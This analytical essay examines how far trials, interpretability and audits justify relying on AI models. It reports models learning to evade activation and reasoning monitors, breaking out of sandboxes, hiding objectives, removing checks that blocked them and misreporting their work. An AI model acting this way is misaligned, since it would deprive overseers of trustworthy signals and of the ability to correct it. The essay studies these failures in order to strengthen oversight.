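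A deliberately absurd trial by Leonard Leibovici (2001) shows the first weakness. He randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections into two groups, and someone then prayed for one group, years after the patients had left hospital. That group turned out to have had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Few people would conclude that prayer alters the past, largely because no known mechanism could do it.

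Critics such as Jeremy Howick argue that good trials can be enough if the effect is larger than any plausible hidden bias could produce, and that reasoning from mechanisms has a poor record, as the heart drugs illustrate. Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not knowledge of the details. This reply accommodates aspirin, but it also narrows the disagreement, because a large, well-run trial is itself evidence that some mechanism exists.

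Neither version of the thesis applies easily to trained models. The weak version is trivial because any effect of a prompt on an output must pass through the model's activations. The strong version requires the correct account of the mechanism, which the available tests often cannot identify because rival accounts may pass all of them. Evidence about a model's mechanisms is most useful when it gives a reason to expect the same effect in untested cases.

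Trials are also weaker evidence about models than about drugs. Human bodies hardly change between a trial and a prescription, but developers replace their models every few months, and OpenAI warns that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Researchers can keep patients from knowing whether they received a drug, but it is getting harder to keep a model from detecting that it is being tested. A bad drug reaction usually affects only some patients because patients differ, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so a user who finds a prompt that makes one copy fail can share it with everyone. However, researchers have one great advantage over doctors because they can repeat experiments on a model without harming patients.

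### When using a regularity destroys it

Economists met a related problem when governments began to base policy on statistical regularities. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such regularities depend on how people make decisions, which in turn depends on the policy in force. In a slightly simplified version of his notation,

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ(λ), ε<sub>t</sub>)

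Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random disturbance, and θ contains the numbers that economists estimate from past data. These numbers depend on λ, the rule the government follows, although economists had treated them as fixed.

Suppose households occasionally receive a one-off payment and save most of it, so each extra pound raises their spending by only 10 pence. A government relies on this figure and makes the payment permanent. Households now expect the money every year, so they spend most of it. The estimate was correct until the new policy made it wrong. The Phillips curve failed in a similar way.

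If developers train a model against a signal they also use to monitor it, the signal may stop tracking the behaviour they care about. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are deceptive, and that a probe on its activations flags 90 of these and no others. The developers penalise flagged answers in further training, and the number of flags falls from 90 to 9. The model may now give only 10 deceptive answers, 9 of which the probe flags. Or it may still give 100, with activations that set off the probe for only 9 of them. The developers can't tell which has happened from the number of flags, and they can no longer rely on the probe to measure deception.

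Experiments confirm that models can learn to evade such probes. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner rewarded models with 7 to 14 billion weights for evading monitors on their activations while otherwise behaving as before. The models easily evaded monitors that scored each token separately, but monitors that scored the text as a whole were much harder to evade. A model trained against one token-level monitor could often evade others it had not been trained against.

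These models had a direct incentive to evade the monitor without changing their behaviour. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case, in which models could cheat on programming tasks and the training penalised signs of deception. Some models learned to justify their cheating in words that the detector accepted. The activations the detector read also drifted even when training included no penalty, so a probe can become unreliable even if nobody trains against it. However, using a signal in training doesn't always ruin it, because a strong penalty could keep models honest when the training also strictly limited how far they moved from their original behaviour.

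The signal can also be a model's written reasoning, as in the accidental training run that Google disclosed in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI proposes that automated graders should not see the reasoning at all, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). This removes the direct pressure but leaves some indirect pressure. If developers retrain a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, they select for not triggering the monitor as well as for good behaviour, though far more weakly than a penalty at every training step would. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses such contamination of the evidence in a section on "Goodharting".

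Monitoring can also weaken from one model to the next for reasons outsiders can't determine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests. A developer that relies on such monitoring has to measure how well it works on each new model, using misbehaviour that the developer planted or can confirm by other means.

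### Three thousand trials without a failure

Someone can have good grounds to rely on a model without any account of its mechanism. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' emails, and tests it on 3,000 emails drawn independently from those it will have to handle. The model makes no serious mistake. If p is the true failure rate, the probability of this result is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

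p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3000</sup> ≈ 0.001

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This is a strong result, but it still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

The bound depends on the company's assumptions about its trials. If it ran only 300 different emails ten times each, the results could be no more informative than 300 trials, and the bound would rise to about 1%. If its checkers notice only half of all serious mistakes, the bound on the true rate is 0.2%. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the trials don't bound the rate in later use.

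The bound also lapses if the inputs change. Suppose that after a product launch, 5% of the emails are of a new kind that the test didn't include. The old bound still applies to the other 95%, but the trials say nothing about the new emails, so the overall rate could be as high as

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

That would be 51,000 failures in a million uses. Transportability theory specifies what the company would have to assume to justify a lower limit. Evidence about the mechanism could support such an assumption, for instance by showing that the model sorts emails by a feature that the new ones share. Testing 300 of the new emails would often be quicker. If the model handled all 300 correctly, the limit for the new emails would be 1% and the overall limit would be about 0.15%, although the company's confidence that both limits hold at once would be slightly below 95%.

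### What a failure costs

Whether 1,000 failures in a million are acceptable depends on what each one does. With some invented costs:

| What one failure does | Cost of one | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a rude reply | $0.10 | $100 |
| Deletes a file that has a backup | $20 | $20,000 |
| Deletes a file that has no backup | $5,000 | $5 million |

The two kinds of deletion differ only in whether someone can reverse them, which changes the cost 250-fold. For the rude replies, the 3,000 trials are more than enough. For files without backups, the company might tolerate one loss in a million uses. Supporting that rate with trials alone would take about 3 million without a failure, and making backups is much cheaper.

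Detecting failures in time also reduces the evidence needed. If an independent check stops 95% of wrongful deletions before they take effect, the model can attempt 20 wrongful deletions per million uses and cause only one loss. About 150,000 trials with no attempted wrongful deletion would support that rate of attempts.

The calculation assumes that the check catches the model's actual failures as reliably as it caught the failures used to measure the check. While running Fable 5.2 on another set of tempting tasks, peralice skimmed the runs that automatic graders had marked as cheating and at first attributed the marks to bugs in the graders. The model's explanations seemed honest, but a closer look showed that it had misreported numbers used in its code. A check that relies on a model's own account of its work is likely to miss this kind of failure.

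If a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, no feasible number of trials would be enough to justify relying on the regularity. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would require 3 billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use. Developers therefore need protection that works even when the model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several such protections, including isolated environments, monitoring and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion into another computer, but too slow to stop the model from deleting a file in the first second.

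### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers now publish some evidence about their models' internal workings in system cards, which report how they tested a model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of 6 or more out of 10 means the internal evidence connects treating the situation as a test to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

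cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a fair criticism. A judge who sees signs of test awareness just before a choice has found only an association, and the model might have made the same choice without that awareness in most of those transcripts. Steering against the awareness, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, and then counting how many choices changed would give an estimate, though one with the same worry about side effects.

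The missing estimate affects how to read the rest of the card. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests. OpenAI's comparison of tests with production is somewhat reassuring, because models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. But it covered only OpenAI's models and one kind of behaviour, and Anthropic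 says that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Internal evidence is most valuable when a model's words reveal nothing. According to *Section 4a*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, interpretability methods regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. An investigator who doesn't know exactly what such a signal represents can still use it to decide which transcripts to read closely. But to treat its absence as proof of good behaviour, the investigator would need to know how often the model breaks rules without producing the signal.

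### Looking for objectives that someone has hidden

Blind audits measure how well investigators can find a fault that someone else already knows about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

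The fourth team could only converse with the model, whereas the other three had its weights and its training data. The exercise suggests that access matters, but it can't separate the value of inspecting the weights from the value of reading the training data. Three successes in four also give a very imprecise estimate of the success rate, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 99%.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many parallel investigations did so in 42%.

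These rates determine how much comfort a clean audit should provide. Suppose that before the audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find a hidden objective 75% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%

It falls only to 6.1% with a 42% success rate, and to 8.8% with a 13% rate. Even these figures hold only if a real hidden objective would be as easy to find as the planted one. The human teams knew there was something to find, which may have made them more persistent than auditors of an ordinary model would be.

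OpenAI uses AI auditors to search models for faults that nobody planted. The auditors can change the task and environment, observe how the model responds and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such discoveries prove that a fault exists, but without planted faults, nobody knows what share of faults the auditors miss.

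### The place of such findings in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but the paper calls that an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was also requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company plans to make adversarial audits a core source of evidence.

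A safety case makes it possible to see which conclusions depend on a partly understood regularity. One example comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that has placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts do not elicit subversion.
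- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim describes the kind of causal regularity that training can undermine, and GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to evade monitoring in some tests is evidence against it. The second claim weakens as models get better at recognising tests. Goodfire, another of the four outside groups, will examine the models' internals, which could provide evidence that depends less on what the models write.

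The claims can also fail together. Suppose a subversive model has a 10% chance of getting past the tests and a 10% chance of getting past the monitors. If the two are independent, it gets past both 1% of the time. But if it gets past both by using the same skill at noticing oversight, the figure could be as high as 10%. Adding a third or fourth kind of evidence helps much less than it appears to if every kind depends on the model not knowing that it is being watched.

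Anthropic's argument about alignment risk consists of numbered claims that it updates for each model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities weakened parts of claims 3 and 4, and that its ability to act covertly had grown, though not enough to invalidate claim 1. Anthropic judged that the conclusions still held because they had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz worries that this method lets a developer dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds. Anthropic would reduce that risk by comparing every new model with the one for which it first made the argument, and by stating in advance how much each claim can weaken before it fails.

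In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.
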